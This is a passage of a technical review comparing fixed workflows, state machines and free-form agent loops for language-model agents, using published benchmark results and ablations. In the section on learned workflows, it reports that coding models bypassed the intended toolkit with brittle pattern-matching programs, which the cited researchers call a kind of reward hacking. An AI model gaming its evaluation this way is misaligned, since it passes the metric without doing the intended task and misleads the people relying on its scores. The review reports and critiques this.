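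Removing the constraint hardly changed the score on Complex WebQuestions, but only 48.1% of the unconstrained model's correct answers came with a path that exists in the graph. In one example, the model wrote a path that gave Tampa as a football player's birthplace, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". As with AMOR's Skin Yard run, checking only the final answer would miss the mistake.

The constraint does not ensure that a model chooses a relevant path. Under the same constraint, Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.3% on WebQuestionsSP without fine-tuning and 92.7% with it. ChatGPT scored 59.3% without a graph. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes mechanisms that restrict a model's options from checks that the result is semantically correct.

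*Last Layer Logits to Logic* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also addressed relevance. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The paper's method sets the logits of tokens outside the graph's paths to minus infinity. It also compares the logits with and without the most relevant paths in the prompt, and raises the logits of tokens that score higher with those paths. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model's top answer was right.

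| Version | WebQuestionsSP | Complex WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.4 | 80.8 |
| Without the graph constraint | 86.2 | 79.5 |
| Without the relevance adjustment | 93.9 | 74.0 |
| Without either | 57.6 | 59.7 |

Either part alone gave most of the gain. On Complex WebQuestions, the constraint added only 1.3 points once the relevance adjustment was in place.

These scores are higher than those in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, but the F1 scores, which here measure how well the answers cover the full set of correct ones, are lower. Li and colleagues report 63.3% and 45.0%, against 74.1% and 61.7% for the earlier method. Each team fine-tuned its own model and compared it with agents that ran on other models, so neither paper shows that constraining tokens is better than letting an agent explore the graph.

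### How Search-R1 learns when to search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model in a free-form loop. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The prompt permits any number of searches, but a cap limits the number of actions. Each search adds three passages to the context.

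The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. No one labels good queries or tells the model when a search is necessary. Training maximises

𝔼[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the question, y is the whole run, r is the reward, and D measures how far the model π has drifted from its starting version π₀.

Suppose the model tries the lighthouse question five times. In two runs it searches and correctly answers "1871", and in three it guesses from memory and is wrong. The average reward is 0.4, so the two good runs are 0.6 above average and the others are 0.4 below. In simplified form, the training method GRPO raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the good runs, including the decision to search and the wording of the query, and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the bad runs. The main experiments used PPO, which estimates the expected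 reward with a second trained model instead of a group average.

The passages in a run come from the search tool, not the model, so the researchers excluded the passages' tokens from training. This raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 34.3% to 43.1%. The model searched more often as training went on.

This result seems to conflict with AMOR, where outcome feedback improved the answers but not the search. One likely reason is AMOR's crude outcome scheme. Search-R1 also generated new runs throughout training, so training could reinforce better search habits as they appeared.

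An outcome reward still can't separate useful searches from useless ones within a successful run. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes newer methods that address this, including IGPO, which rewards each turn for the information it adds, and TeaRAG, which also rewards efficiency.

### How much of the gain comes from the loop

The researchers trained Search-R1 on questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of general questions, and tested it on seven question sets. Every method that searched used the same retriever and 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows average exact-match scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B.

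| Method | Search | Reinforcement learning | Three general sets | Four multi-hop sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | No | 22.7 | 14.6 |
| R1 | None | Yes | 34.6 | 22.4 |
| Fixed retrieval | Once, with the original question | No | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| IRCoT | Repeated, in a fixed cycle | No | 33.4 | 14.5 |
| Search-o1 | Free-form loop | No | 24.2 | 17.9 |
| Search-R1 | Free-form loop | Yes | 52.5 | 36.1 |

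Across all seven sets, Search-R1 averaged 43.1%, fixed retrieval 30.4% and the untrained loop 20.6%. Without training, the loop did worse than a single search, which fits ReAct's poor results in the AMOR paper. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 beat fixed retrieval by only three to six points, depending on the starting version.

The systems in the comparison with fixed retrieval differ in both control and training. Jin and colleagues did not report a fixed pipeline trained in the same way, but we can roughly estimate its score by adding the gain from training without search to the gain from fixed retrieval without training, which gives about 56% on the general sets and 28% on the multi-hop sets.

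On that estimate, the free-form loop adds about eight points on multi-hop questions but nothing on general ones. This is plausible because a single search often can't find a fact that depends on the result of an earlier search. But the estimate is crude because the two gains may overlap or reinforce each other. It also doesn't show whether a trained state machine that searches several times would do as well.

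*ReSearch* (2025) also trained a search loop using reinforcement learning, with no examples of reasoning steps to imitate. The developers of Tongyi DeepResearch, a later research agent, defend a plain loop over a more elaborate design. A strong trained loop shows that designers don't need to fix the order of steps to get good results, but it doesn't show that fixing the order would have made the results worse. Modular systems can use reinforcement learning too. Tang and colleagues describe MMOA-RAG, which jointly trains separate agents for rewriting queries, retrieving, selecting passages and writing answers.

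### Fixed and model-directed retrieval on the same documents

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a fixed pipeline and an agent. The pipeline decides whether to search, rewrites the query, retrieves documents, reorders them by relevance and then answers. The agent has one search tool and can use it at any point, rewrite the query in any way, and search again.

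The experiments compared the two designs one function at a time. For the decision to search, the test set mixed questions that needed the documents with irrelevant ones. The metric was F1, which combines the share of necessary searches that the system made with the share of its searches that were necessary. For the other functions, the metric was NDCG, a score out of 100 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

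| Function | Questions | Fixed pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search (F1) | Finance | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| | English grammar forum | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| | Claims to verify | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Rewriting the query (NDCG) | General questions | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| | Claims to verify | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| | Finance | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| | English grammar forum | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Choosing the best documents (NDCG) | Finance | 51.0 | 43.4 |
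| | English grammar forum | 48.0 | 44.4 |

The agent rewrote queries better than the other design did, but most of its advantage came from the general questions. On finance and grammar questions, searching with the user's original words worked better than using either design's rewrites.

The agent did badly at deciding whether to check factual claims, apparently because it searched too rarely. According to Ferrazzi and colleagues' figures, it searched for only 49.3% of the claims that needed it, and about 94% of the searches it made were necessary. It may have relied too much on its own memory. Ferrazzi and colleagues instead attribute the poor result to unnecessary searches. A designer who wants every claim checked can make the search compulsory.

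The fixed pipeline was better at choosing documents because it had a separate model for reordering them. The agent could have made up for this by searching again, but it did so only 10% of the time, and when it did, an average of 53% of the documents it retrieved were the same as before. The two systems therefore differed in their tools as much as in their control. The researchers suggest giving agents a reordering step too.

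On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. Since neither design was consistently better at retrieval, the extra tokens and time are hard to justify on these tasks. But the question sets averaged only 1.2 to 2.6 relevant documents per question, and none consists of multi-hop questions, on which Search-R1 gained most. The main comparisons also measure retrieval, not the accuracy of the final answers.

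Tang and colleagues reach a similar view in their review, based on existing literature rather than a new experiment. They consider model-directed retrieval useful when no one can specify the path in advance, and say a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simpler questions.

A fixed pipeline's results also depend on how well someone has tuned it. *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026) presents an agent that tries different pipeline settings, works out whether each failure came from retrieval or from writing the answer, and picks the next settings to test. On a set of healthcare documents, its pipelines reached a median accuracy of 77%, compared with 71.5% for the strongest alternative, and cost about 58% as much per question. They could also match the alternative's accuracy at about 22% of its cost. A loop may therefore beat an untuned pipeline only because the pipeline's settings were poor.

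### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

After process feedback, AMOR scored 45.8% on HotpotQA, while Search-R1 scored 43.3%. Both used models with about seven billion parameters, but the scores alone do not establish that the state machine was slightly better.

However, Search-R1 had a newer base model and a different retriever, and the two agents trained on different data. AMOR also benefited from its limit of two sub-queries. Any of these differences could produce a 2.5-point gap in either direction. When Jin and colleagues switched from PPO to GRPO and kept the same loop, Search-R1's HotpotQA score fell from 43.3% to 32.6%, a drop about four times as large as the gap between the two agents.

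The finite-state prompting score of 33.3% on the same dataset is even less comparable, because that agent was given ten paragraphs that included the relevant ones and never had to search Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues sensibly interpret each result within its own study's data, models and budget and don't rank the results against each other.

None of these studies compares fixed and free ordering of the same modules with a current frontier model. Ferrazzi and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen3 models, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. When they replaced small Qwen3 models with larger ones, up to 32 billion parameters, both designs improved at similar rates. This gives no sign that loops benefit more from stronger models, but the range of sizes is too narrow to tell us much about frontier models.

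A cleaner test would keep the model, modules, documents and budget the same and vary only whether code or the model chooses the next module. The 19-task comparison in the next section comes closer by giving both designs the same tools.

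## The same tools under a fixed workflow and under a loop

AMOR differed from ReAct in its relevance check, contexts and instructions, as well as in how the next step was chosen. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed several of these differences. For each of 19 tasks, they built one set of tools and ran it under both a hand-written workflow and a ReAct loop, always with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows were more accurate on average and much cheaper. The fixed order of steps may not be why they were more accurate, because the researchers spent weeks tuning the workflows and gave the loops a default prompt.

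### How one toolkit can serve both designs

Besides ordinary tools, a toolkit could contain what the researchers call pseudo-tools. A pseudo-tool looks like a program function, with a name, a list of inputs, an output type and a plain-English description of its job. When the workflow or the loop calls it, the program sends the description and the inputs to a language model in a separate call and returns the reply as the function's output. That call includes nothing else from the run. A pseudo-tool is therefore a module with a narrow context, much like AMOR's Judge, except that a loop can use it too.

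In the MedCalc tasks, the agent computes a medical score from a description of a patient. One toolkit for these tasks has three tools, which identify the right calculator, extract the patient's values and compute the score. A fixed workflow calls them in that order. In a loop, the model chooses which tools to call, what inputs to supply and when to answer.

The workflows are Python functions, so they can also branch. In tau-bench Retail, where the agent serves customers of an online shop, one pseudo-tool selects which variant of the workflow to run. This makes the workflow a branching machine on the scale set out earlier.

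### Accuracy and cost on 19 tasks

The table shows seven of the tasks and the average for all 19. The last accuracy column is for a single model call with the same prompt as the loop but no tools. Accuracy is in percent, and cost is in dollars per 100 cases.

| Task | Workflow | Loop | One call, no tools | Workflow cost | Loop cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (questions about financial reports) | 75 | 32 | 62 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
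| RuleArena Tax (US income tax) | 50 | 15 | 11 | 1.01 | 3.49 |
| MedAgentBench (tasks in medical records) | 87 | 69 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| MedCalc Formulas | 81 | 82 | 60 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Date Understanding | 84 | 93 | 52 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Penguins in a Table | 63 | 72 | 93 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| tau-bench Retail | 52 | 56 | 11 | 4.75 | 7.03 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64 | 56 | 47 | 0.70 | 1.66 |

The workflow won 12 tasks and the loop won seven. That count is weak evidence, since two equally good designs would split 19 tasks at least this unevenly about 36% of the time. The sizes of the wins are more informative. The loop never won by more than nine points, while the workflow won seven tasks by 12 points or more. However, without two of the tasks, FinQA and RuleArena Tax, the workflow's average lead falls from eight points to four.

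The 19 tasks are also not fully independent, because many belong to the same families. The loop did better on all four short puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, and the workflow did better on all nine tasks from three other families. Each co-author built the agents for one to three benchmarks, so some of the pattern may reflect differences in how the co-authors built them.

The cost result is much more consistent, with the workflow cheaper on every task. The saving ranged from almost nothing on MedAgentBench to about 90% on a set of arithmetic problems. On MedCalc Formulas, the two designs were equally accurate, but the loop cost eight times as much. On tau-bench Retail, the loop got about two more of the 54 test cases right and cost nearly 50% more.

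A single call without tools beat both designs on two of the tasks where the loop beat the workflow. It scored 93% on Penguins in a Table. On Geometric Shapes, it scored 53%, compared with 35% for the loop and 30% for the workflow.

### Tuning as another explanation

The researchers spent about six weeks building and refining the agents, and they tuned the workflows on validation data. The loop's prompt came automatically from the task description, so the loop had the same tools but not the researchers' knowledge of how to combine them. Kumar and colleagues describe the loop as a test of what happens without that knowledge. The eight-point gap therefore combines the effect of knowing a good procedure with the effect of enforcing it in code.

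Their tests of single prompts suggest that knowing the procedure matters a lot, even when no code makes the model follow it. With the default prompt and no tools, the model averaged 47%. With prompts tuned by hand, it averaged 56%, the same as the loop with its full toolkit, and cost $0.46 per 100 cases. This gain of nine points is slightly larger than the workflow's lead over the loop. Much of it came from instructions that suggested steps to follow. Without them, the average was 50%.

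The tuned prompt beat the hand-written workflow on nine of the 19 tasks but failed almost completely on MedAgentBench and tau-bench Retail, which require access to external records. On the other 17 tasks, the workflow averaged 63%, the tuned prompt 62% and the loop 55%. A loop with similar instructions in its prompt might have closed much of the gap, but the main comparison did not include one.

FinQA is another reason for caution, because more than a quarter of the workflow's total lead comes from this one task. The loop scored 32% on it, about half of what the same prompt scored without tools. ReAct had the same problem in the AMOR experiments.

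Part of the problem was that the loop's tool calls often failed because of errors in their syntax or content. The researchers say that tuning can reduce these errors but is slow and expensive. In separate experiments, DeepSeek models wrote their tool calls in a format that the surrounding software did not recognise, so no tools ran and every affected loop scored zero. The 19-task comparison can't have had this fault throughout, since the loop scored 69% on MedAgentBench, where the model without tools scored zero. Workflows avoid this fault because code calls the tools, so the model can't get the format of the call wrong.

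The study also tested a design between the two. For each question, the model wrote a complete program of tool calls before seeing any results, and the computer then ran it. This design averaged 49%, below the loop, and cost $0.90 per 100 cases. It beat both other designs on two tasks, scoring 43% on Geometric Shapes and 67% on a task about where people would look for objects that others have moved. On the
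 second task, the workflow scored 58% and the loop 36%. Still, the design's average suggests that fixing the steps in advance doesn't help much unless the steps are good.

### The same procedure as a prompt and as a state machine

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of enforcement because it gives the loop the whole procedure as text. Its customer-support benchmark, JourneyBench, has 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loan applications and telecommunications. Each domain has a graph of tasks with rules for moving between them. Before approving a loan, for example, the agent must verify the applicant's identity and assess the risk. A language model wrote the graphs, and five contact-centre workers had to approve each one.

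The first agent receives the whole graph as one long prompt, with if-then statements for the branches, and has all the tools from the start. The model decides what to do at every turn, so this is a free-form loop, though it doesn't write out thoughts as ReAct does. The second agent is a state machine. The model receives the instructions and tools for one state at a time, and code uses each tool's output to select the next state.

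A conversation scores zero if the agent misses a tool call, adds an extra one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score is the share of tool inputs that the agent filled in correctly. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the long prompt first and the state machine second.

| Model | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | The customer omits information |
|---|---|---|---|
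| GPT-4o | 87.1 / 87.3 | 51.1 / 85.7 | 30.9 / 53.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0 / 71.8 | 32.6 / 81.6 | 26.3 / 41.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.4 / 50.4 | 28.5 / 77.6 | 24.0 / 45.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 23.7 / 31.1 | 26.4 / 34.5 | 25.6 / 33.2 |

Across all conversations, the state machine raised GPT-4o's score from 56.4 to 71.7. Almost all of the gain came from conversations where something went wrong. When everything worked, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed the written procedure as well as the state machine did. The two weaker models did not, so a designer may need the state machine more when the model follows long instructions poorly.

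In conversations where a tool fails or an input is missing, the correct behaviour is to stop before any call that can no longer succeed. The agent with the long prompt often carried on, whereas the state machine usually halted. Stopping early also makes the correct sequence of calls shorter, which probably explains why three of the four models scored higher under the state machine when a tool failed than when nothing went wrong.

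The score somewhat favours the state machine, because it measures adherence to the graph that the state machine enforces. An agent that solved the customer's problem by another route would get zero. The two agents also differ in prompt length and number of tools, so the gain is not due to the transition rule alone. Code can also enforce individual rules on a loop, but Balaji and colleagues did not test that. They excluded ReAct because they considered it too slow for live conversations. They work for Observe.AI, which already uses the state-machine design to handle over 6,000 calls a day.

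Even so, both agents in this experiment had the same written procedure, and enforcing it in code still helped when a step failed. The 19-task study leaves open whether enforcement in code adds anything to a written procedure.

### Experiments in which the loop did better

*Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ReAct with three simple workflows on 200 HotpotQA questions. All four used the same model and the same keyword-based search tool.

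| Design | F1 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without searching | 7.2 | 93 |
| Search once, then answer | 16.3 | 451 |
| Search twice, then answer | 17.0 | 514 |
| Search, verify, then answer | 6.3 | 1,041 |
| ReAct | 26.6 | 547 |

ReAct scored almost ten points more than the best workflow and used only slightly more tokens. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, and it fits the rough estimate from Search-R1 that a loop helps on multi-hop questions. Adding a second search to every question raised the score by less than a point.

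The workflows were weak baselines, though. The one with a verification step scored lower than the model did without searching, so that step was probably harming good answers. All the scores are also far below AMOR's with GPT-3.5, although AMOR used a different search tool and different questions. The experiment shows that a loop can beat a crude workflow when both have the same tools. Kumar and colleagues found roughly the reverse when they compared tuned workflows with an untuned loop.

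The same paper proposes a controller that chooses among five actions, including searching, verifying and stopping. Code scores each action using the model's own estimates of how much the action would help and how uncertain the model is. This version makes the choice of the next step explicit, but it scored 23.6, slightly below ReAct, and used more than twice as many tokens.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also held the model, tools and scoring constant while comparing one agent in a loop with six systems that divide the work among several agents. Over ten benchmarks, mostly maths, coding and reading, five of the six systems scored between 1.7 and 8.8 points below the single agent. The six systems differ from the single agent in the number and roles of their agents as well as in control, so most of the results are weak evidence about fixed workflows.

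The most relevant of the six is Jarvis, which plans the task, assigns the parts, carries them out and writes the answer, always in that order. On the ten benchmarks, Jarvis scored 69.3% and the single agent 76.7%, though Jarvis used about a third as many tokens. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reading files, Jarvis scored 46.7% and the single agent 37.6%, and Jarvis again used fewer tokens. If the GAIA result holds up, fixed stages can help on the long, varied tasks for which designers usually recommend a loop. But it comes from a single run, and the gap is 15 questions out of 165.

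### How much freedom to go back

A designer who uses a graph still has to choose how many transitions to allow. In *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Gharzeddine and Saab (2026) varied this number. A model divided each task into about three to nine subtasks, and another model call chose the next one based on conditions written in plain English. In the restricted version, the agent could repeat the current subtask, move forward or stop. In the unrestricted version, it could go from any subtask to any other. Gharzeddine and Saab compared both versions with ReAct, mainly on GPT-4o-mini.

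The unrestricted graph meets the definition of a state machine, but it allows subtasks in any order. In practice it is close to a loop in which the model must pick its next step from a short list.

The best design depended on the task. In TextCraft, a game where the agent makes items from recipes, the necessary steps follow a known order, and the freedom to go back often just added overhead. In ALFWorld, the text game set in a household, the agent can't see where objects are and often looks in the wrong place. It explored better and succeeded more often with the unrestricted graph. On open-ended financial questions, success was low with every design, and the researchers suggest that the agents needed better retrieval and checking.

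Gharzeddine and Saab stress that these are three benchmarks, not three types of task. But the pattern fits the earlier coverage argument. A restricted graph loses little when the designer can foresee the order of steps and more when the agent has to discover it.

### A workflow with and without retries

Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, compared a fixed workflow with what they call reflective agents. The task was to list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 NeurIPS papers, with at most five records per paper. All the systems used the same seven-billion-parameter model and the same software for reading PDFs.

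The workflow read each paper, extracted its title and other details, listed the dataset names and then described each dataset. The two reflective agents also scored quality after each step, could retry up to twice and kept a memory of earlier papers. One scored its work by fixed rules, and the other also asked the model for a diagnosis.

| System | Records | Papers with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 158 | 42 |
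| Agent with rule-based checks | 165 | 43 |
| Agent that also asks the model for a diagnosis | 168 | 43 |

Some of the additional records may be wrong, because there was no full list of right answers to check them against. The systems also disagreed more than their totals show. The workflow and the first agent had 136 records in common, but the agent found 29 that the workflow missed and missed 22 that the workflow found. Some of this may be random variation, since each system was run only once.

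The agents' log had 50,189 lines, compared with 7,084 for the workflow. Both agents wrote to the same log, so they produced about three and a half times as many lines per run as the workflow. The researchers count this richer log as an improvement in controllability, which they define to include how much of a system's behaviour a person can observe. In this report's terms, that is closer to inspectability, and a longer log improves it only if people can find the relevant lines.

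One of their examples shows how a retry can be wasted. The agent found no datasets in a paper on reinforcement learning theory, gave this result a quality score of 0.10 and tried again with more of the text. After the second retry also found nothing, it skipped the step and logged the reason. The researchers treat this as a failure that the agent reported but could not fix. Judging by its title, though, the paper may well contain no datasets, in which case the first answer was right. The checker treated an empty list as a mistake, so it would reject the correct answer for any such paper.

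The study's reflective agents follow the same fixed sequence of steps as the workflow and differ mainly in their checks, retries and memory, so the study doesn't test free-form control. The researchers also designed an agent that would choose among 12 tools at every step, but had not run it when they published.

### Learning a workflow from examples

Critics of fixed workflows often point out that someone has to design a new one for every kind of task. Kumar and colleagues tried to automate the design with two methods.

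In the first, called code distillation, a coding model receives the toolkit, examples of inputs with their correct outputs, and records of successful runs. It writes several candidate workflows as Python functions. A program tests them on training cases, keeps the best one, and sends the cases it failed back to the model for another round. A function can also decline to answer, in which case the system uses a single model call instead.

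The second method improves a workflow by trial and error. It starts from either the hand-written workflow or a draft that a model builds from the toolkit alone. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the code, some failed cases and the edit history, and proposes a change. The program keeps the change if accuracy on the training cases rises, or if training accuracy stays the same and accuracy on a second set rises.

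The researchers also had a model create new pseudo-tools. It gave each reasoning step in recorded runs a label, such as "verify suspect alibi", and turned the most common kinds of step into functions.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the eight tasks in this part of the study. The middle column leaves out three tasks for which at least one method produced a program that never called a language model. Costs are in dollars per 100 cases, and programs that never called a model count as free.

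| Control | Toolkit | All eight tasks | Five tasks that always used a model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written workflow | Hand-written | 55 | 64 | 0.49 |
| ReAct loop | Hand-written | 44 | 52 | 1.15 |
| ReAct loop | Learned | 54 | 64 | 11.17 |
| Code distillation | Hand-written | 67 | 62 | 0.42 |
| Code distillation | Learned | 65 | 55 | 0.59 |
| Trial and error from the hand-written workflow | Hand-written | 62 | 66 | 0.49 |
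| Trial and error from the toolkit | Hand-written | 69 | 70 | 0.32 |
| Trial and error from the toolkit | Learned | 76 | 67 | 0.55 |

Across all eight tasks, every learned workflow beat the hand-written one, by up to 21 points. On the five tasks that always used a model, the largest gain was about six points, and code distillation brought no gain. Most of the improvement therefore came from the other three tasks, which were planning trips, arranging meetings and applying the rules for trades between basketball teams.

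On those tasks, the coding models bypassed the toolkit by writing programs, some hundreds of steps long, that extracted the facts by matching patterns in the text and then searched for a solution. On trip planning, accuracy rose from 21% to 100%. The researchers call this a kind of "reward hacking", although most of the programs also worked on new cases from the same benchmark.

Such a program is excellent when inputs always have the same format, since it is accurate and costs almost nothing to run. But a program that relies on particular wording may fail when real users phrase their requests differently, so its coverage could be nearly complete on the benchmark but poor in use. It is also harder to inspect than the designer wanted, because it no longer consists of a few named steps.

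The remaining gain of about six points may be partly an artefact. According to the paper, the trial-and-error scores come from each run's best round, chosen using the same cases that produced the reported score, which tends to inflate them. The gains also depended on a much stronger model at the design stage. That expense may be sensible, since the strong model is needed only once and the system then runs on a cheaper one.

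The loop's average also rose, from 44% to 54%, when it received learned pseudo-tools. This almost matched the hand-written workflow, and the two were equal on the five tasks that always used a model. So much of the loop's disadvantage seems to have come from a toolkit that suited the workflow better. The improved loop cost over 20 times as much as the workflow, mainly because of the basketball task, where it cost $68.40 per 100 cases.

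### Having a model write the state machine

Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2025), in *MetaAgent*, had a model design an explicit state machine from a short description of a type of task, with no training examples. The design process has three steps:

- The model defines a small set of agents, each with its own instructions and tools.
- It writes the states and the transitions. Each state has an agent, an instruction and a list of other agents that will receive the output. Each transition has a condition in plain English.
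- It compares the states in pairs and merges those whose roles are too similar, until no more merges are possible.

When the machine runs, a second model call checks each output against the conditions for leaving the current state. If none is met, the agent gets feedback and tries again in the same state. A cap on the number of transitions ends runs that don't finish.

For software development, the model produced a machine with four states: write the requirements, write the code, test it and submit it. If the test fails, the machine returns to the coding state. The agent can reach the final state only if the code passes, so this machine satisfies the deletion test described earlier. But it has no transition from testing back to the requirements, so if the requirements are wrong, the agent can only keep rewriting the code.

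The researchers ran the machines with GPT-4o. On five small programs, including the games Snake and 2048, the generated machine passed 17 of 20 checks, while MetaGPT, a pipeline designed by people, passed 7. On five machine-learning tasks, the generated machine scored 0.83 out of 1, and Data Interpreter, a system built for such tasks, scored 0.86.

Removing the transitions that lead back to earlier states cut the software score from 17 checks to seven, the same as MetaGPT's. In that version, the tester could find a bug but could not send it back to the programmer. Without the merging step, the score was 13, because unnecessary states filled the context with text. The samples are tiny, but the first effect is large and has an obvious cause.

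The results on text tasks come more from the tools than from the state machine. The generated system scored 60% on the GPQA science questions, compared with 55% for the best alternative, but only the generated system had a search engine and could run code. Without those tools it scored 52%. Removing them also lowered its score on a creative writing task from 86% to 79%, the same as the best alternative.

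The experiments show that a model can write a usable state machine, but none included a ReAct loop with the same tools, so it is unclear whether the machine is better than letting the model choose its steps as it goes. Designing the software machine took 5,378 of the 47,752 tokens counted for design and use together, and the finished machine can be reused for every task of the same type.

The quality of the design still matters. On the machine-learning tasks, replacing GPT-4o with the weaker GPT-3.5 as the designer lowered the average from 0.83 to about 0.46. Using GPT-3.5 to run a machine designed by GPT-4o lowered it to about 0.31. (The averages printed in the paper are slightly different and don't match its scores for the individual tasks.)

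A generated machine also guarantees less than its diagram suggests. One condition in the software machine requires code to be "clean, efficient, and functional", and the model that judges this has the same instructions as the model that wrote the code. The transition rule ensures a check takes place, but the researchers did not measure how often the check accepts bad work.

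## Recovering from failed steps

In the customer-support experiment above, enforcing a procedure in code helped most when a tool failed or a customer left something out. StateFlow, which Wu and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024, provides earlier evidence on recovery. They also removed its states one at a time, which helps show which states produce the benefit.

### How StateFlow handles a failed query

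The main test was InterCode SQL, a set of 1,034 questions that an agent answers by running up to ten commands on a database. SHOW TABLES lists the tables, DESC lists the columns of one table, and SELECT retrieves data.

| State | What happens | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Init | Code runs SHOW TABLES | Observe |
| Observe | The model looks up a relevant table with DESC | Solve; Error if the command fails |
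| Solve | The model writes a SELECT query, or looks up another table | Verify after a working SELECT; Solve after a working DESC; Error if the command fails |
| Verify | The model judges whether the output answers the question exactly | End if it submits; otherwise as for Solve |
| Error | The model reads the error message, then fixes the query or looks up a table | As for Solve |
| End | The run stops | None |

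Code picks the next state based on the type of command and whether the database returned an error message. The model still influences the path because it writes the commands.

One question asks for the names and grades of all the high-school students in a database. ReAct's prompt includes a handwritten example run on this question. The table compares that run with the path StateFlow's rules would produce if the model made no mistakes.

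| Step | ReAct's worked example | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SELECT from "high_schoolers"; error, no such table | Init: SHOW TABLES |
| 2 | SHOW TABLES; finds "highschooler" | Observe: DESC highschooler |
| 3 | DESC highschooler | Solve: SELECT from "highschooler" |
| 4 | SELECT from "highschooler" | Verify: submit |
| 5 | Submit | – |

In the ReAct example, the model recovers well but wastes a step on a guess. The worked examples in that prompt all start with a query that fails, so the model learned from them to guess first.

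If the model guesses a table's name wrong in StateFlow's Solve state, the error message sends it to the Error state. The instructions there tell it to read the message and look up another table if necessary, but the model still has to work out the correction. A query that runs but answers the wrong question doesn't trigger Error, so the model can catch the mistake only in the Verify state, where it judges its own work.

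### Better instructions or better structure

Wu and colleagues also rewrote ReAct's worked examples so that they begin by listing the tables. The table shows the percentages of questions solved and commands that failed, and the cost of the whole test in dollars. The last three rows give results with one state removed at a time, for GPT-3.5 only.

| Version | GPT-3.5: solved | Failed commands | Cost | GPT-4: solved | Failed commands | Cost |
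|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7 | 16.3 | 17.7 | 60.2 | 3.9 | 147 |
| ReAct, rewritten prompt | 57.7 | 3.8 | 18.1 | 57.9 | 2.5 | 141 |
| StateFlow | 63.7 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 69.3 | 1.9 | 36 |
| StateFlow without Verify | 62.3 | 6.0 | 3.7 | – | – | – |
| StateFlow without Error | 58.8 | 11.6 | 4.1 | – | – | – |
| StateFlow without Observe | 57.8 | 17.0 | 4.6 | – | – | – |

With GPT-3.5, rewriting the prompt closed seven points of the 13-point gap between ReAct and StateFlow. Slightly more than half of the gap therefore came from a poor procedure in the original prompt, which a designer could fix without a state machine.

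The other six points are unlikely to be chance, but they may not come from the transitions. StateFlow instructs the model to return only the requested fields, and the benchmark counts a question as solved only if the answer is exactly right. The rewrite changed the order of commands in ReAct's examples and doesn't seem to have added this instruction. The rewritten loop also had fewer failed commands than StateFlow but still solved fewer questions, so avoiding failed commands doesn't explain StateFlow's lead over it.

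With GPT-4, the rewrite lowered the score by about two points, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 rarely wrote a failing command even with the original prompt, so a better order could not have helped much. StateFlow still beat ReAct by nine points. Its specific instructions, shorter prompts and transitions could all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

With GPT-3.5, removing the Error state lowered StateFlow's score by about five points, and removing Observe lowered it by about six. Without Observe, 17.0% of commands failed, about the same as for the original ReAct, so preventing errors helped at least as much as recovering from them. Without either state, StateFlow did about as well as the rewritten loop. Removing Verify lowered the score by only 1.4 points, or 15 questions, which may be due to chance. This fits the earlier calculations, in which a checker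 that accepts most wrong answers adds little. Each state also has its own instructions, so removing Error removes both the transition and the advice to read the error message.

Recovery seems to have mattered more on difficult questions. Among the questions StateFlow solved, 20% of the hardest passed through the Error state, compared with 9% of the easy ones. StateFlow solved 36.7% of the hardest questions, while the rewritten ReAct solved 19.9%. On medium questions, the rewritten ReAct did slightly better, solving 66.1% compared with StateFlow's 62.9%.

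The cost saving came mostly from shorter prompts. ReAct sent a 2,043-token prompt with every call, while StateFlow's longest instruction was about 400 tokens. Repeating ReAct's prompt accounts for roughly 11,000 of the 16,500 input tokens it used per question. A loop with a shorter prompt would have achieved much of the same saving.

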